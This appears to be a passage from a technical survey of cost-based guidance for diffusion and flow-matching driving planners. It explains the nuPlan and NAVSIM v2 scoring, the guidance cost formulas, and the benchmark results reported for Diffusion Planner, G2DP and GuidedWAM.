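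When a planner controls a vehicle in closed loop, guidance has to fit within the time available for planning. A planner that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each plan, including the time to compute every guidance gradient. An on-board planner also controls only one vehicle, so it has to predict what the others will do. CTG controls every vehicle in the scene, so its collision cost uses paths that the simulated cars will start to follow.

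Errors also carry over from one plan to the next, because the vehicle's controller follows each plan imperfectly and the next plan starts from wherever the vehicle ended up. That may be a position that human drivers rarely reached. Zheng and colleagues train their network to recover by shifting the vehicle's starting state at random and joining it to the recorded path two seconds later with a smooth curve. Without this step, the model's score on one test set fell from 89.19 to 76.53. A guided vehicle relies on the same ability to recover, because guidance also moves it away from what the recorded driver did.

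### nuPlan's two closed-loop scores

Both planners were developed on nuPlan, which combines a simulator with about 1,300 hours of driving data from four cities. Under the competition rules from nuPlan (2023), scenarios last up to 15 seconds and run at ten steps per second, and the planner has up to one second to compute each step. The simulation pauses while the planner computes, so a good score doesn't show that the planner is fast enough for a real car.

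The simulator has two closed-loop modes. In non-reactive mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the controlled vehicle does. In reactive mode, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements because their behaviour is hard to model (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024).

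Both modes distort the test. A replayed car will drive into the back of the controlled vehicle if it brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, and *CaRL* (2025) notes that even standing still can cause a collision. IDM cars brake, but *nuPlan-R* (2025) argues that they lack the variety and judgement of human drivers, which makes the interaction too simple. On Val14, a set of about 1,100 scenarios, replaying the human driver's own path scores 93.53 out of 100 in non-reactive mode and 80.32 in reactive mode, probably because a replayed path can't adapt when the traffic around it no longer matches the recording.

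For each scenario, nuPlan computes

score = 100 · P · (5·progress + 5·time-to-collision + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort) / 16,

where every term lies between 0 and 1 and P is a product of penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and making too little progress. A vehicle that covers 80% of the expected distance, fails the comfort check and passes everything else scores 81. If it hits a moving car through its own fault, it scores zero. (Being struck from behind does not count as its fault.) *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) confirms that the penalties mostly reduce a scenario to zero. An average of 90 can therefore mean 90 in every scenario, or full marks in nine out of ten and a crash in the tenth.

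### Diffusion Planner generates the plan and the prediction together

Diffusion Planner generates a plan for the controlled vehicle together with predictions for its ten nearest neighbours. Each of these eleven trajectories gives a position and the sine and cosine of the heading every 0.1 seconds for eight seconds. The network is a transformer that receives the lanes, the route, static objects and two seconds of the neighbours' past movement. Its attention layers pass information between the noisy trajectories at every sampling step, so the plan and the predictions can adapt to each other. For example, if the plan pulls out in front of another car, the network can predict that the other car will slow down. Diffusion-ES cannot represent this reaction because it assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity.

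Zheng and colleagues do not give the network the controlled vehicle's speed and acceleration. A planner that receives these inputs can learn to continue its current motion instead of responding to the scene. Adding them lowered the score from 89.19 to 78.65.

Unlike CTG, Diffusion Planner outputs positions rather than accelerations, so no motion model keeps its path drivable. A separate controller turns the plan into motion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the driven path differs from the planned one, so a plan can satisfy a cost that the driven path violates.

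Diffusion Planner samples with DPM-Solver++, a numerical method that follows the deterministic version of the denoising process in larger steps, so it needs only 10 steps where CTG takes 100. It also reduces the randomness of the samples, because a planner that switches between equally good manoeuvres every tenth of a second would drive badly. The model produces about 20 plans per second on one A6000 graphics processor.

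Other groups measured longer times. *LAP* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports 203 milliseconds per plan for Diffusion Planner, and *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) reports 101 milliseconds for the complete pipeline. The groups may have used different hardware or timed different parts of the process, which could explain the spread. None of the three figures is described as including guidance, which would add a backward pass through the network at every guided step. The two slower measurements already exceed the 100 milliseconds available for each plan at ten plans per second, which leaves no time for guidance.

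The two later papers cut the time to about 20 milliseconds by sampling in one or two steps. This leaves few chances to apply guidance, and no later steps in which the network could repair an awkward correction. Reddy and colleagues instead generate several plans and use a learned scorer to choose one.

### The guidance costs

Diffusion Planner evaluates its costs on the clean estimate and differentiates through the network. The formulas below use Ψ(z) = e^z − z, whose slope is zero at z = 0 and rises steeply for positive z.

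**Collision.** Let D be the signed distance between the outlines of the controlled vehicle and one neighbour at one future step, negative if they overlap. The cost is

C = (1/ω) · [ A₊ + A₋ ],

where A₊ is the average of Ψ(ω · max(0, 1 − D/r)) over all pairs of neighbour and time step with D > 0, and A₋ is the same average over pairs with D < 0. The constant r sets the distance at which the cost begins to act, and ω sets how sharply it rises. For a pair closer than r, the slope with respect to D is

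−(e^(ω(1 − D/r)) − 1) / r,

divided by the number of pairs in its group. With ω = 1, the push is 0 at distance r, 0.65/r at half that distance and 1.72/r when the cars touch.

Ten neighbours and 80 steps make 800 pairs, so in a single average one overlapping pair would carry a weight of only 1/800. Averaging the overlapping pairs separately gives that pair full weight. A near miss still shares its average with hundreds of harmless pairs, so the printed formula gives a weak push before contact and a much stronger one as soon as the outlines overlap.

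**Drivable area.** Let M be the distance by which the vehicle is outside its lane area at a given step, and zero while it is inside. The program reads M from a precomputed distance map. The cost is

C = (1/ω) · Σ Ψ(ω M) / (number of steps with M > 0),

with a small constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero, as in the collision averages.

**Target speed.** For an average planned speed v and a requested range from v_low to v_high,

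C = max(0, v_low − v)² + max(0, v − v_high)².

**Comfort.** For jerk j at each step, a limit j_max and a step length Δ,

C = average of [ max(0, (|j| − j_max) · Δ³) ]².

Multiplying by Δ³ converts jerk back into a displacement in metres, which keeps the gradient on a scale similar to that of position.

In the paper, the differences in the last two formulas have the opposite sign to those given here, which contradicts the paper's own text. The printed speed cost would pull every plan towards the middle of the range, so a car asked to drive at 10 to 14 m/s would be drawn to 12 m/s. The printed comfort cost is more harmful because it is zero only when jerk reaches or exceeds the limit, so minimising it would make the ride rougher. An implementation should use the signs given here.

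Zheng and colleagues chose these costs to test whether the model could support several kinds of guidance, and they say the costs may not be optimal. Based on their experiments, they recommend smooth costs that produce a gradient only when something is wrong, and whose gradients stay similar in size across situations. They also recommend adjusting speed through position, for instance by changing the length of the path.

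A single cost can solve one problem and cause another. In an example on the project page, Zheng and colleagues apply only the collision cost while another vehicle approaches from behind, and the controlled vehicle leaves the road to avoid it. When they add the drivable-area cost, the controlled vehicle avoids the other vehicle while staying on the road.

### A wrong prediction on crossing paths

All the collision cost knows about another driver is the predicted path. A small example shows how much depends on it. The controlled car drives east at 10 m/s, another car drives north at 10 m/s, and their lanes cross at a right angle. To keep the arithmetic short, use a simpler cost based on the distance dₖ between the cars' centres at time step k:

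C = ½ Σ max(0, 6 − dₖ)².

Let xₖ be the controlled car's position along its lane, measured from the crossing. Whenever dₖ is below 6 metres, following the negative gradient pushes xₖ by

(6 − dₖ) · xₖ / dₖ.

A positive push moves the car forward and a negative push holds it back. If the planner predicts that the other car will be one metre further from the crossing than the controlled car, but the other car ends up one metre nearer, the prediction is wrong by 2 metres.

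| Time (s) | Controlled car (m) | Other car, predicted (m) | Distance (m) | Push | Other car, actual (m) | Distance (m) | Correct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −4 | −5 | 6.4 | 0 | −3 | 5.0 | −0.80 |
| 1.8 | −2 | −3 | 3.6 | −1.33 | −1 | 2.2 | −3.37 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | +3.37 | 3 | 3.6 | +1.33 |
| 2.4 | 4 | 3 | 5.0 | +0.80 | 5 | 6.4 | 0 |
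| Sum | | | | +2.84 | | | −2.84 |

If the car stays in its lane and can only shift its whole plan forwards or backwards, the sum determines the direction of the shift. The sum computed from the predicted positions pushes the car to speed up and cross first, while the sum from the actual positions pushes it equally hard to brake.

A weak correction brings the cars closer together. Moving the plan forward by 1 metre increases the predicted minimum distance between their centres from 0.7 to 1.4 metres, but reduces the actual minimum from 0.7 metres to zero. A correction of 7.5 metres would fully satisfy the cost on the predicted path, where the centres stay at least 6 metres apart. The actual minimum would be 4.6 metres, and the corners of two cars 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide would just touch.

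Replanning helps because the prediction usually improves as the other car gets closer. But by then the controlled car has already accelerated and has less room to stop.

Joint generation can also let the sampler lower the collision cost by predicting that the neighbour will move out of the way, which has no effect on the real driver. The cost depends on the distance between the two cars, so it has a gradient with respect to the other car's path too, and Diffusion Planner's guidance, as printed, differentiates with respect to all eleven noisy trajectories. An implementation can prevent this by holding the neighbours' predicted paths fixed when it computes the gradient, but the paper doesn't say whether Zheng and colleagues did so.

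### Diffusion Planner's results come from the base model and from refinement

Diffusion Planner reports benchmark scores for the trained model alone and for the model followed by a rule-based refinement module. The module shifts the model's plan to create alternatives, scores them all and picks the best. PDM-Closed, the hand-designed planner from the previous section, is included for comparison.

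| Test set and mode | Replayed human driver | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner | Diffusion Planner with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, non-reactive | 93.53 | 92.84 | 89.87 | 94.26 |
| Val14, reactive | 80.32 | 92.12 | 82.80 | 92.90 |
| Test14-hard, non-reactive | 85.96 | 65.08 | 75.99 | 78.87 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 68.80 | 75.19 | 69.22 | 82.00 |

The model beat PDM-Closed by almost 11 points on difficult scenarios with replayed traffic, a strong result for a network without hand-written rules. With reactive traffic, it scored below PDM-Closed on both sets, and refinement added 10 points on one and nearly 13 on the other. The claim that the planner surpasses human performance is based mainly on the refined version. Zheng and colleagues also tested the unrefined model on 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle, where it scored 92.08 and the next-best planner scored 90.89.

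The evidence for guidance consists of individual scenes. Zheng and colleagues plot the paths driven from the same starting position with and without the collision cost or the drivable-area cost, and mark where the unguided car had a safety incident. In another scene, they hide the lane speed limits from the network and request a speed of 10 to 14 m/s. The guided car stays close to that range, while the unguided car drives more slowly. A fourth plot shows lower jerk when they add the comfort cost to the collision cost.

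These cases show that the gradients can have the intended effect, but not how often guidance prevents a collision or causes one in a scene that would have gone well without it. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism, and their paper provides part of the missing measurement.

### G2DP turns a predicted map into a gradient

G2DP generates a three-second trajectory for the controlled vehicle only. A second network, which Yu and colleagues train separately and then freeze, predicts the surrounding traffic as one occupancy grid for every tenth of a second. Each grid covers 100 by 100 metres in 0.25-metre cells, and each cell's value is the probability that something will occupy it at that moment.

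The program also builds a route map R, which assigns a low cost to cells that are close to the route and further along it. For each future step τ it combines the two:

ψ_τ = γ · O_τ + (1 − γ) · R,

where O_τ is the occupancy grid and γ is 0.95. Stacking the 30 combined grids gives a cost for every place and time. A cell in the middle of a junction may be expensive at one second, while another car crosses it, and cheap at two.

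To score a plan, the program places the vehicle's rectangular outline on the grid for each step, using the vehicle's position and heading at that step. The outline covers about 190 cells. The cost of a step is the mean of the 15 highest values inside the outline, and the cost of the plan is the sum over all steps. Averaging every cell would understate a collision at one corner, while using only the highest value would let a single mispredicted cell determine the step's cost. On Val14, the planner scored 86.33 with the full average, 90.58 with the maximum and 92.26 with the top 15.

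A point inside the outline usually falls between cell centres, so the program interpolates its cost from the four nearest values according to distance, which provides the gradient. Suppose the cost is 0.2 at one centre and 0.6 at the next to the right, 0.25 metres away. The cost rises by 1.6 per metre between them, so guidance pushes the point to the left. The average slope at the 15 selected points determines the push on the vehicle's position. Turning the vehicle also moves these points, so the cost has a gradient with respect to heading too.

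Only the route map provides a slope where the predicted occupancy is flat, as on an empty road or deep inside a large occupied area. The route map also keeps the planner from resolving every conflict by braking. When Yu and colleagues removed it by setting γ = 1, the planner braked too cautiously and had more rear-end collisions with replayed traffic.

G2DP evaluates the cost on the noisy trajectory, so it needs no backward pass through the planner. This would be a poor approximation early in sampling, but Yu and colleagues apply guidance only in the last two of ten steps, when little noise remains. Earlier guidance did not improve the reactive score and sometimes lowered it. Late guidance can adjust a manoeuvre but is unlikely to replace it, for example by switching a plan from passing a stopped truck on the left to passing it on the right. Yu and colleagues call the extra computation minimal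 but give no timings, and the occupancy network must also run for every plan.

A grid can represent uncertainty about where another car will be, which a single predicted path can't, but that uncertainty doesn't always produce a useful gradient. If the two positions of the other car in the crossing example are equally likely, the average push is zero, and the cost favors neither speeding up nor braking. The grids also don't change in response to the controlled vehicle's plan, so a gap that would open if the vehicle began to merge may still appear occupied.

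### How much of G2DP's gain comes from guidance

Yu and colleagues isolate the effect of guidance by running three versions of the same planner on Test14-hard with non-reactive traffic. The first has no guidance. The second uses distance-based costs like those of Diffusion Planner and receives the neighbours' recorded future paths, so its predictions are perfect. The third uses the cost grid.

| Measure (higher is better) | No guidance | Distance-based guidance, perfect predictions | Grid guidance |
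|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.70 | 74.74 | 80.05 |
| Collision avoidance | 89.24 | 89.88 | 92.83 |
| Time to collision | 80.88 | 81.14 | 85.82 |
| Drivable area | 93.75 | 93.48 | 94.85 |
| Progress along the recorded route | 87.90 | 87.84 | 90.18 |
| Comfort | 93.38 | 83.25 | 91.92 |

Grid guidance added 3.35 points and removed about a third of the shortfall in collision avoidance. The gain is probably real, because when Zhang and colleagues re-ran the unrefined Diffusion Planner on six combinations of test set and mode, their scores differed from the published ones by at most 0.55 points. But it may be somewhat overstated, because Yu and colleagues compared settings for the guidance strength, the sampling steps, γ and the number of cells on Test14-hard itself.

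Distance-based guidance lowered the overall score even though it had the true future paths, so prediction errors can't explain the drop. Collision avoidance barely improved and comfort fell by ten points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to abrupt manoeuvres late in sampling. This experiment is the closest to a large-scale test of Diffusion Planner's collision cost, but it comes from a competing group using a different network, and better tuning might improve the result.

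More than half of the paper's headline gain of 7.2 points comes from ignoring past movement. The paper measures this gain against Flow Planner, the strongest earlier planner trained by imitation, on Test14-hard with reactive traffic. Flow Planner scored 70.42, standard G2DP scored 73.91, and a version of G2DP that uses only the neighbours' current positions and speeds scored 77.61. It is unknown how much of standard G2DP's 3.5-point lead over Flow Planner comes from guidance, because the paper tested G2DP without guidance only in replayed traffic.

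The same caution applies to interPlan, a set of 335 hand-made scenarios with difficult interactions. The abstract reports a gain of 10.15 points in collision avoidance "over the unguided approach", but that approach is Diffusion Planner, a different model with a longer horizon, and the G2DP version is again the one without history. Standard G2DP scored 61.74 overall on interPlan, close to Flow Planner's 61.82. It did much better than Flow Planner on scenes with jaywalking pedestrians (51.12 against 43.57) and worse on scenes that require steering around an obstacle (66.71 against 72.96).

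Rule-based refinement also narrows the gap between guided and unguided planners. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, the same kind of module raised G2DP without history from 77.61 to 81.74 and Diffusion Planner from 69.22 to 82.00. With replayed traffic, G2DP still led after refinement, scoring 80.76 to Diffusion Planner's 78.87.

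## GuidedWAM: adding a driving objective to frozen camera-based models

The planners in the previous section receive lanes and surrounding vehicles as coordinates. Camera-based planners work from images, and many recent ones have billions of parameters, so a backward pass through the network at every sampling step is slow. GuidedWAM, by Su and colleagues, guides three frozen camera-based models without that backward pass. The researchers also compared guidance with projection, which corrects the plan after sampling, under the same constraint.

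### World action models

A video model that predicts what a camera will see next has to learn how cars, pedestrians and scenery move. A world action model reuses this knowledge for driving. Its developers further train a large pretrained video generator on recorded drives, so that the same network, or a smaller one attached to it, also produces a plan.

The three models that GuidedWAM steers connect video and planning differently. *DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a five-billion-parameter video generator. It first generates the coming seconds of video in compressed form, then the car movements that fit it. *DriveLaW* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) passes the internal features of a video generator to a separate planning network. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses video prediction only during training. When driving, it plans from the current camera image without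 generating video, which cut planning time from about 1.5 seconds to 0.5 seconds with no loss of quality. All three models sample the plan with flow matching.

These models accept a navigation command but have no input for other requests, such as "keep an extra half metre from the road edge". Su and colleagues argue that each new objective would otherwise require collecting suitable training data and retraining a model with billions of parameters. The original training took a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues used 48 graphics processors for 100,000 iterations, and Zhao and colleagues also used 48. Simplifying the training can also make the model less accurate. When Shi and colleagues dropped video prediction from the training, the average position error over four seconds rose from 0.83 to 1.23 metres.

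SimWAM's results weaken the argument, however. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model with reinforcement learning on a single graphics processor, by training small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. On an easier version of the benchmark described below, the share of plans that left the drivable area fell from 2.0% to 0.9%. A developer who can write an objective as a reward can therefore add it without the original training budget, but still needs a training run. A badly designed run can make the model worse. Without a term that kept the model close to its earlier behaviour, the overall score dropped from 90.3 to 84.3. The case for guidance is strongest for temporary requests, because a developer can switch a cost function on or off between plans.

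### A gradient that stops at the clean estimate

At each sampling step, GuidedWAM takes the velocity u from the frozen network and forms the clean estimate m = xₜ − t·u. It converts this estimate into positions and headings and computes the cost C on them. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the noisy trajectory is

∇C(m(xₜ)) = Jᵀ g, with J = I − t · ∂u/∂xₜ,

where g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the clean estimate. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, describes how the clean estimate responds to small changes in the noisy trajectory. Multiplying by it requires a backward pass through the network.

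GuidedWAM replaces J with the identity matrix, a shortcut that Su and colleagues take from an earlier method called manifold-preserving guided diffusion. This treats the clean estimate as if it moved exactly as far as the noisy trajectory. Converting the correction from the score to the velocity gives

u′ = u + λ(t) · g, where in theory λ(t) = γ t / (1 − t).

The sampler steps against the velocity, so adding g moves the trajectory towards a lower cost. The network runs forward once per step, as in ordinary sampling, and the program differentiates only the cost formula.

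The speed example from the first section shows what the shortcut changes. In that example, the frozen model's speeds have a standard deviation of 2 m/s and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Speed is the only quantity, so J is a single number.

| Noise level t | J | Multiplier of the gradient with J | Multiplier without J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 9 |
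| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The multipliers are for γ = 1. At high noise, the clean estimate barely changes with the noisy speed, so J is close to zero and keeps the correction moderate. Without J, the multiplier grows without limit as t approaches 1, where the clean estimate is least informative.

In a full trajectory, J also links the waypoints. If neighbouring waypoints tend to move together in the frozen model's output, multiplying by Jᵀ spreads a push on one of them to the others. Without J, the push can bend the plan at one point, and the network has to smooth out the bend in later steps.

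### A window, normalised gradients and a fixed cap

Su and colleagues therefore replace the theoretical schedule with a window over the noise levels. The guidance strength is zero during the noisiest steps, rises linearly to a maximum, stays there through the middle of sampling and falls again. The frozen model runs the last steps without guidance, so it can repair small irregularities. G2DP, by contrast, applies guidance only in the last two of its ten steps.

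The program also divides the gradient of every cost by its own length before combining them:

Δ = Σ wᵢ gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖.

The weights wᵢ then set the relative importance of the costs, regardless of their units. With a single cost, normalisation also makes the size of the push independent of how serious the violation is. Suppose a cost penalises the square of any intrusion into a half-metre margin at the road edge, and the plan intrudes by 0.2 metres at one waypoint and 0.7 metres at another. The normalised sideways pushes are 0.27 and 0.96. They would be the same if the intrusions were 2 and 7 centimetres. CTG's optimiser has a similar effect, so in both systems the designer has to find one strength that suits both slight and serious violations.

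Finally, a cap limits the correction to a fraction c of the model's own velocity. In early runs, the program measured that velocity again at every step. A correction that made the trajectory implausible increased the next velocity, which raised the cap and allowed a larger correction. If c were 0.5 and every correction added its full size to the next velocity, the velocity would be 7.6 times as large after five steps. In practice it grew several-fold, and some four-second plans ended more than a kilometre outside the road network, which would require the car to travel at over 900 km/h.

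The final version measures the length of the velocity once, at the first guided step, and keeps that value ρ for the rest of sampling:

λ(t) · ‖Δ‖ ≤ c · ρ.

A bad push can no longer loosen the limit on the next one.

### How NAVSIM v2 scores a plan

Su and colleagues tested GuidedWAM on the hard split of NAVSIM v2, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, designed it to capture some effects of closed-loop driving without running a full simulation. Its score, the extended predictive driver model score (EPDMS), resembles nuPlan's:

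EPDMS = 100 · P · (5·progress + 5·time-to-collision + 2·lane keeping + 2·history comfort + 2·extended comfort) / 16.

P is the product of four terms, which cover at-fault collisions, the drivable area, the driving direction and traffic lights. A plan that leaves the road scores zero, however well it does otherwise. Extended comfort compares the plans from two consecutive frames, so it falls when the plan changes abruptly between them. The benchmark doesn't count a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, for example by crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

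The test has two stages. In the first, the planner receives real camera images and returns a four-second plan, which a simulated car follows to the end without replanning. In the second, the planner receives synthetic images of the scene from positions near the human driver's location four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side, and makes a new plan from each. This stage tests whether the planner can recover from an unusual position. The hard split contains 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones.

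The first-stage score is multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores, which favours starting positions close to the end of the first plan. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the official program makes each weight proportional to exp(−d²/0.2), where d is the distance in metres. Synthetic starting positions lie 5 metres apart along the road. If the first plan ends 2.4 metres from one and 2.6 metres from the next, the nearer position gets 99.3% of the weight. If the plan ended 20 centimetres closer to the next position, that position would get 99.3% instead. A small correction to the first plan can therefore change which synthetic scene determines the result.

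Multiplying the stage scores also makes the final scores low. The highest score in the benchmark's March 2026 ranking was 56.6, by PDM-Closed, which receives the true positions of all vehicles instead of camera images. Across 83 planners, a reduced version of the EPDMS explained 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. Those planners also received true positions, so the correlation may not hold for camera-based planners.

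### Fewer plans off the road, but as many collisions

The benchmark forbids planners from using the recorded map, so Su and colleagues estimated the distance to the road edge from the front cameras. Their cost function takes effect when a corner of the vehicle comes within half a metre of the estimated edge. The guided results are averages over three runs, while the unguided ones come from single runs.

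| Measure (higher is better) | DriveLaW | DriveWAM | SimWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS, frozen model | 30.0 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| EPDMS, guided | 33.6 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Drivable area, real scenes | 88.4 → 94.9 | 92.7 → 95.9 | 92.4 → 95.7 |
| Drivable area, synthetic scenes | 67.4 → 71.5 | 76.4 → 77.6 | 78.5 → 79.8 |
| No collision, synthetic scenes | 82.3 → 82.7 | 81.9 → 82.3 | 82.1 → 82.1 |

All three models improved, and DriveLaW, which left the road most often, gained the most. Guidance removed 43% to 56% of the shortfall in the drivable-area score in real scenes, but only 5% to 13% in synthetic scenes. Plans that already stayed on the road hardly changed, because the cost was active in only about 15% of the scenes that the models passed without guidance.

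Collisions stayed at the same level. A road-edge cost would not be expected to prevent them, but Su and colleagues report that a clearance cost did not help either. The clearance cost assumed that other vehicles keep their current velocity. A gradient from a wrong prediction can push the car the wrong way, as the crossing example in the previous section showed. The simulated traffic in this benchmark also reacts to the car, which a constant-velocity prediction leaves out.

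Guided SimWAM had the highest score among the world action models in the comparison, but other camera-based planners score much higher. Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 47.0 for *DriveVLA-M0*, which they train by imitation. They store the scenes in which the model fails. When it meets a similar scene, the program retrieves the stored cases and uses them to update small add-on matrices before the model plans. In synthetic scenes, DriveVLA-M0 collides less than guided SimWAM (91.1 against 82.1 on the collision term) but drives less far (65.5 against 86.5 on progress). DrivoR, the planner that TOAD later improved, scored 54.5 in the March 2026 ranking.

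### Guidance compared with projection

A simpler way to keep a plan on the road is to let the frozen model finish the plan and then move it back inside the road's edge. Su and colleagues compared this projection with guidance under the same constraint. Both methods used a half-metre margin and the true drivable area from the map, which is normally unavailable in the benchmark.

| Model | Method | EPDMS | Synthetic scenes with the car off the road | Extended comfort, synthetic scenes |
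|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW | None | 30.0 | 26.0% | 57.9 |
| DriveLaW | Guidance | 34.8 | 22.7% | 58.0 |
| DriveLaW | Projection | 37.7 | 16.6% | 51.2 |
| DriveWAM | None | 35.9 | 20.9% | 73.0 |
| DriveWAM | Guidance | 39.2 | 18.5% | 71.4 |
| DriveWAM | Projection | 40.3 | 15.2% | 66.0 |
| SimWAM | None | 37.8 | 18.7% | 72.8 |
| SimWAM | Guidance | 39.2 | 18.0% | 71.6 |
| SimWAM | Projection | 41.0 | 14.0% | 65.3 |

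Projection scored higher on every model and removed between a quarter and just over a third of the off-road failures. Guidance removed at most an eighth, even though it now used the true road edge. Errors in the camera-based estimate therefore can't be the main reason guidance helped so little in synthetic scenes.

The size of the required correction is a more likely reason. A car that starts up to 2 metres from its usual position may need a large change of course. In a test on 40 scenes where DriveWAM had left the road, guidance at usable strengths moved the end of the plan by about half a metre. The largest projections moved a plan by more than 2 metres.

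With projection, the car still went off the road in 14–17% of synthetic scenes. Projection intervened in a third of the scenes and found no feasible plan in an eighth of them. The simulated car also follows its plan only approximately, so it may leave the road even when the plan stays on it. [Barrier methods](#) are meant to turn this kind of correction into a guarantee, under assumptions examined in a later section.

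Projection lowered extended comfort by about seven points on each model, while guidance lowered it by less than two. In the scenes where both methods brought the car back onto the road, extended comfort averaged 72.5 for projected plans, 80.7 for guided plans and 82.6 for unguided plans. Su and colleagues show one such scene, in which the unguided plan drifts towards the right-hand edge. Projection leaves the plan unchanged until the car's outline crosses the margin, then bends it sharply. The guided plan takes a slightly different heading from the first waypoint, because the frozen network reshapes the whole plan after each push.

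The EPDMS gives this difference little weight. Extended comfort counts for 2 parts in 16, so losing seven points on it lowers a stage's score by less than one point, whereas leaving the road reduces the score to zero. The simulated car's controller also smooths out part of the bend before the benchmark measures comfort. For a constraint as important as staying on the road, the results favour projection. Guidance suits preferences better, since a passenger would notice the sharp bend that projection creates. A developer could also guide the sampler and then project whatever still violates the constraint, but Su and colleagues report no test of this combination. Their projection was basic, and a version that also penalised abrupt changes might lose less comfort.

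### Sensitivity to strength and schedule

The best strength was 4 for DriveWAM and 0.05 for SimWAM and DriveLaW. Differences in scale explain only a small part of this gap. The best correction was about 45% of the model's own velocity for DriveWAM and 1.4% for the other two, which is still a factor of about 30. Su and colleagues give no cause, so a developer has to recalibrate the strength for every new model.

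The guidance strength also has to be set carefully. DriveWAM improved at strengths from 1 to 4 but did worse at 6 than without guidance. The other two models improved at strengths between 0.01 and 0.10 but got much worse at 0.20, where DriveLaW scored four points below its unguided result.

The window proved essential for DriveWAM. With a uniform schedule, which applies the same strength at all noise levels, its score fell from 37.7 to 31.2, below the 35.9 it achieved without guidance. In the 40 off-road scenes, Su and colleagues also counted plans with more than three times the usual jitter. At a strength of 4, the uniform schedule produced such plans in 10% of scenes and the window in none. At 32, the uniform schedule produced them in 40%. At 128, however, the window did worse than the uniform schedule.

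Omitting the Jacobian saved a great deal of time:

| Model | Network's forward pass, per step | Guidance without J | Guidance with J | EPDMS without J | EPDMS with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW | 42–48 ms | 0.1 ms | 50.4 ms | 34.1 | 29.9 |
| DriveWAM | 36 ms | 1.9 ms | 72.5 ms | 37.7 | 36.3 |
| SimWAM | 16 ms | 1.4 ms | 14.3 ms | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The shortcut added less than 10% to the time for each sampling step, while the full gradient added between 88% and about 200%. The full gradient raised peak memory use by only 1.6 gigabytes at most. Su and colleagues ran the full gradient at the strength they had chosen for the shortcut, so the scores don't show that it steers worse. As the speed example shows, J rescales the correction differently at each noise level, so the same strength is unlikely to suit both methods. A separately tuned full gradient might match or beat the shortcut,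 but it would still be much slower.

### Combining costs

Using map information again, Su and colleagues added a cost for facing against the lane direction and another for distance from the lane centre.

| Costs | DriveLaW | DriveWAM | SimWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area and direction | 34.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| Drivable area and lane centre | 33.3 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| All three | 33.0 | 39.6 | 38.9 |

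The direction cost had almost no effect on its own. Su and colleagues report a gain of 0.4 to 0.8 points from adding it to the drivable-area cost, although their comparison with projection already lists 34.8 for DriveLaW with the drivable-area cost alone. The direction cost raised the driving-direction score in synthetic scenes by one to five points and lowered extended comfort by four to eleven.

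Using all three costs gave a lower score than using two because the lane-centre cost acts in every scene, even where the plan was already good. Normalisation may make this worse, because a car 1 centimetre from the lane centre gets as strong a push as a car 1 metre away, so guidance can keep moving it from side to side. Costs that are zero until something goes wrong avoid this problem, and Zheng and colleagues recommend them for Diffusion Planner.

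Su and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can't reconcile two contradictory costs, and suggest signal temporal logic as the natural solution. But as the roadworks example showed, its minimum operator can also lead to a plan that breaks both rules.

### Tuning on the test scenes, and objectives still untested

The hard split has no separate validation set, so Su and colleagues chose the guidance strength on the same scenes they used for the final scores. To estimate how much this inflated the results, they divided the 450 real scenes into halves, each with its own synthetic scenes. They chose the strength and the cost function's parameters on one half, measured the score on the other, and swapped the halves.

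| Model | Best score when tuned on all scenes | Cross-fitted score | 95% interval for the gain when tuned on all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW | 34.1 | 33.5 | 1.9 to 6.3 |
| DriveWAM | 38.2 | 37.7 | 0.5 to 4.2 |
| SimWAM | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.8 to 3.8 |

The gains largely survived cross-fitting, so tuning on the test scenes does not account for them. However, the intervals are for the tuned gains. DriveWAM's gain fell by half a point under cross-fitting, and subtracting that from its interval would bring the lower limit to about zero. Cross-fitting also covers only the strength and the cost's parameters, not the design of the window and the cap.

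Su and colleagues did not test GuidedWAM in closed loop because, they explain, existing closed-loop simulators for camera-based planners still differ too much from real driving. The second stage of NAVSIM v2 tests recovery from an unusual position, but the guided car never replans repeatedly from positions its own earlier plans produced. The models also sampled deterministically, so the useful range of guidance strengths may differ for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.

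The paper motivates guidance with objectives such as a temporary speed limit, more clearance around pedestrians or a passenger's comfort. The costs it evaluates are instead for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping near the lane centre, which the recorded drivers already did. The frozen models usually plan this way without guidance, so the experiments mainly show that guidance can correct occasional failures. Steering a model to 30 km/h on a road where everyone in the training data drove at 50 would be a harder test. EPDMS couldn't measure success on that test, because it has no term for speed limits and its progress term would penalise the slower car.

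## STRELGen: optimising the starting noise to produce dangerous scenarios

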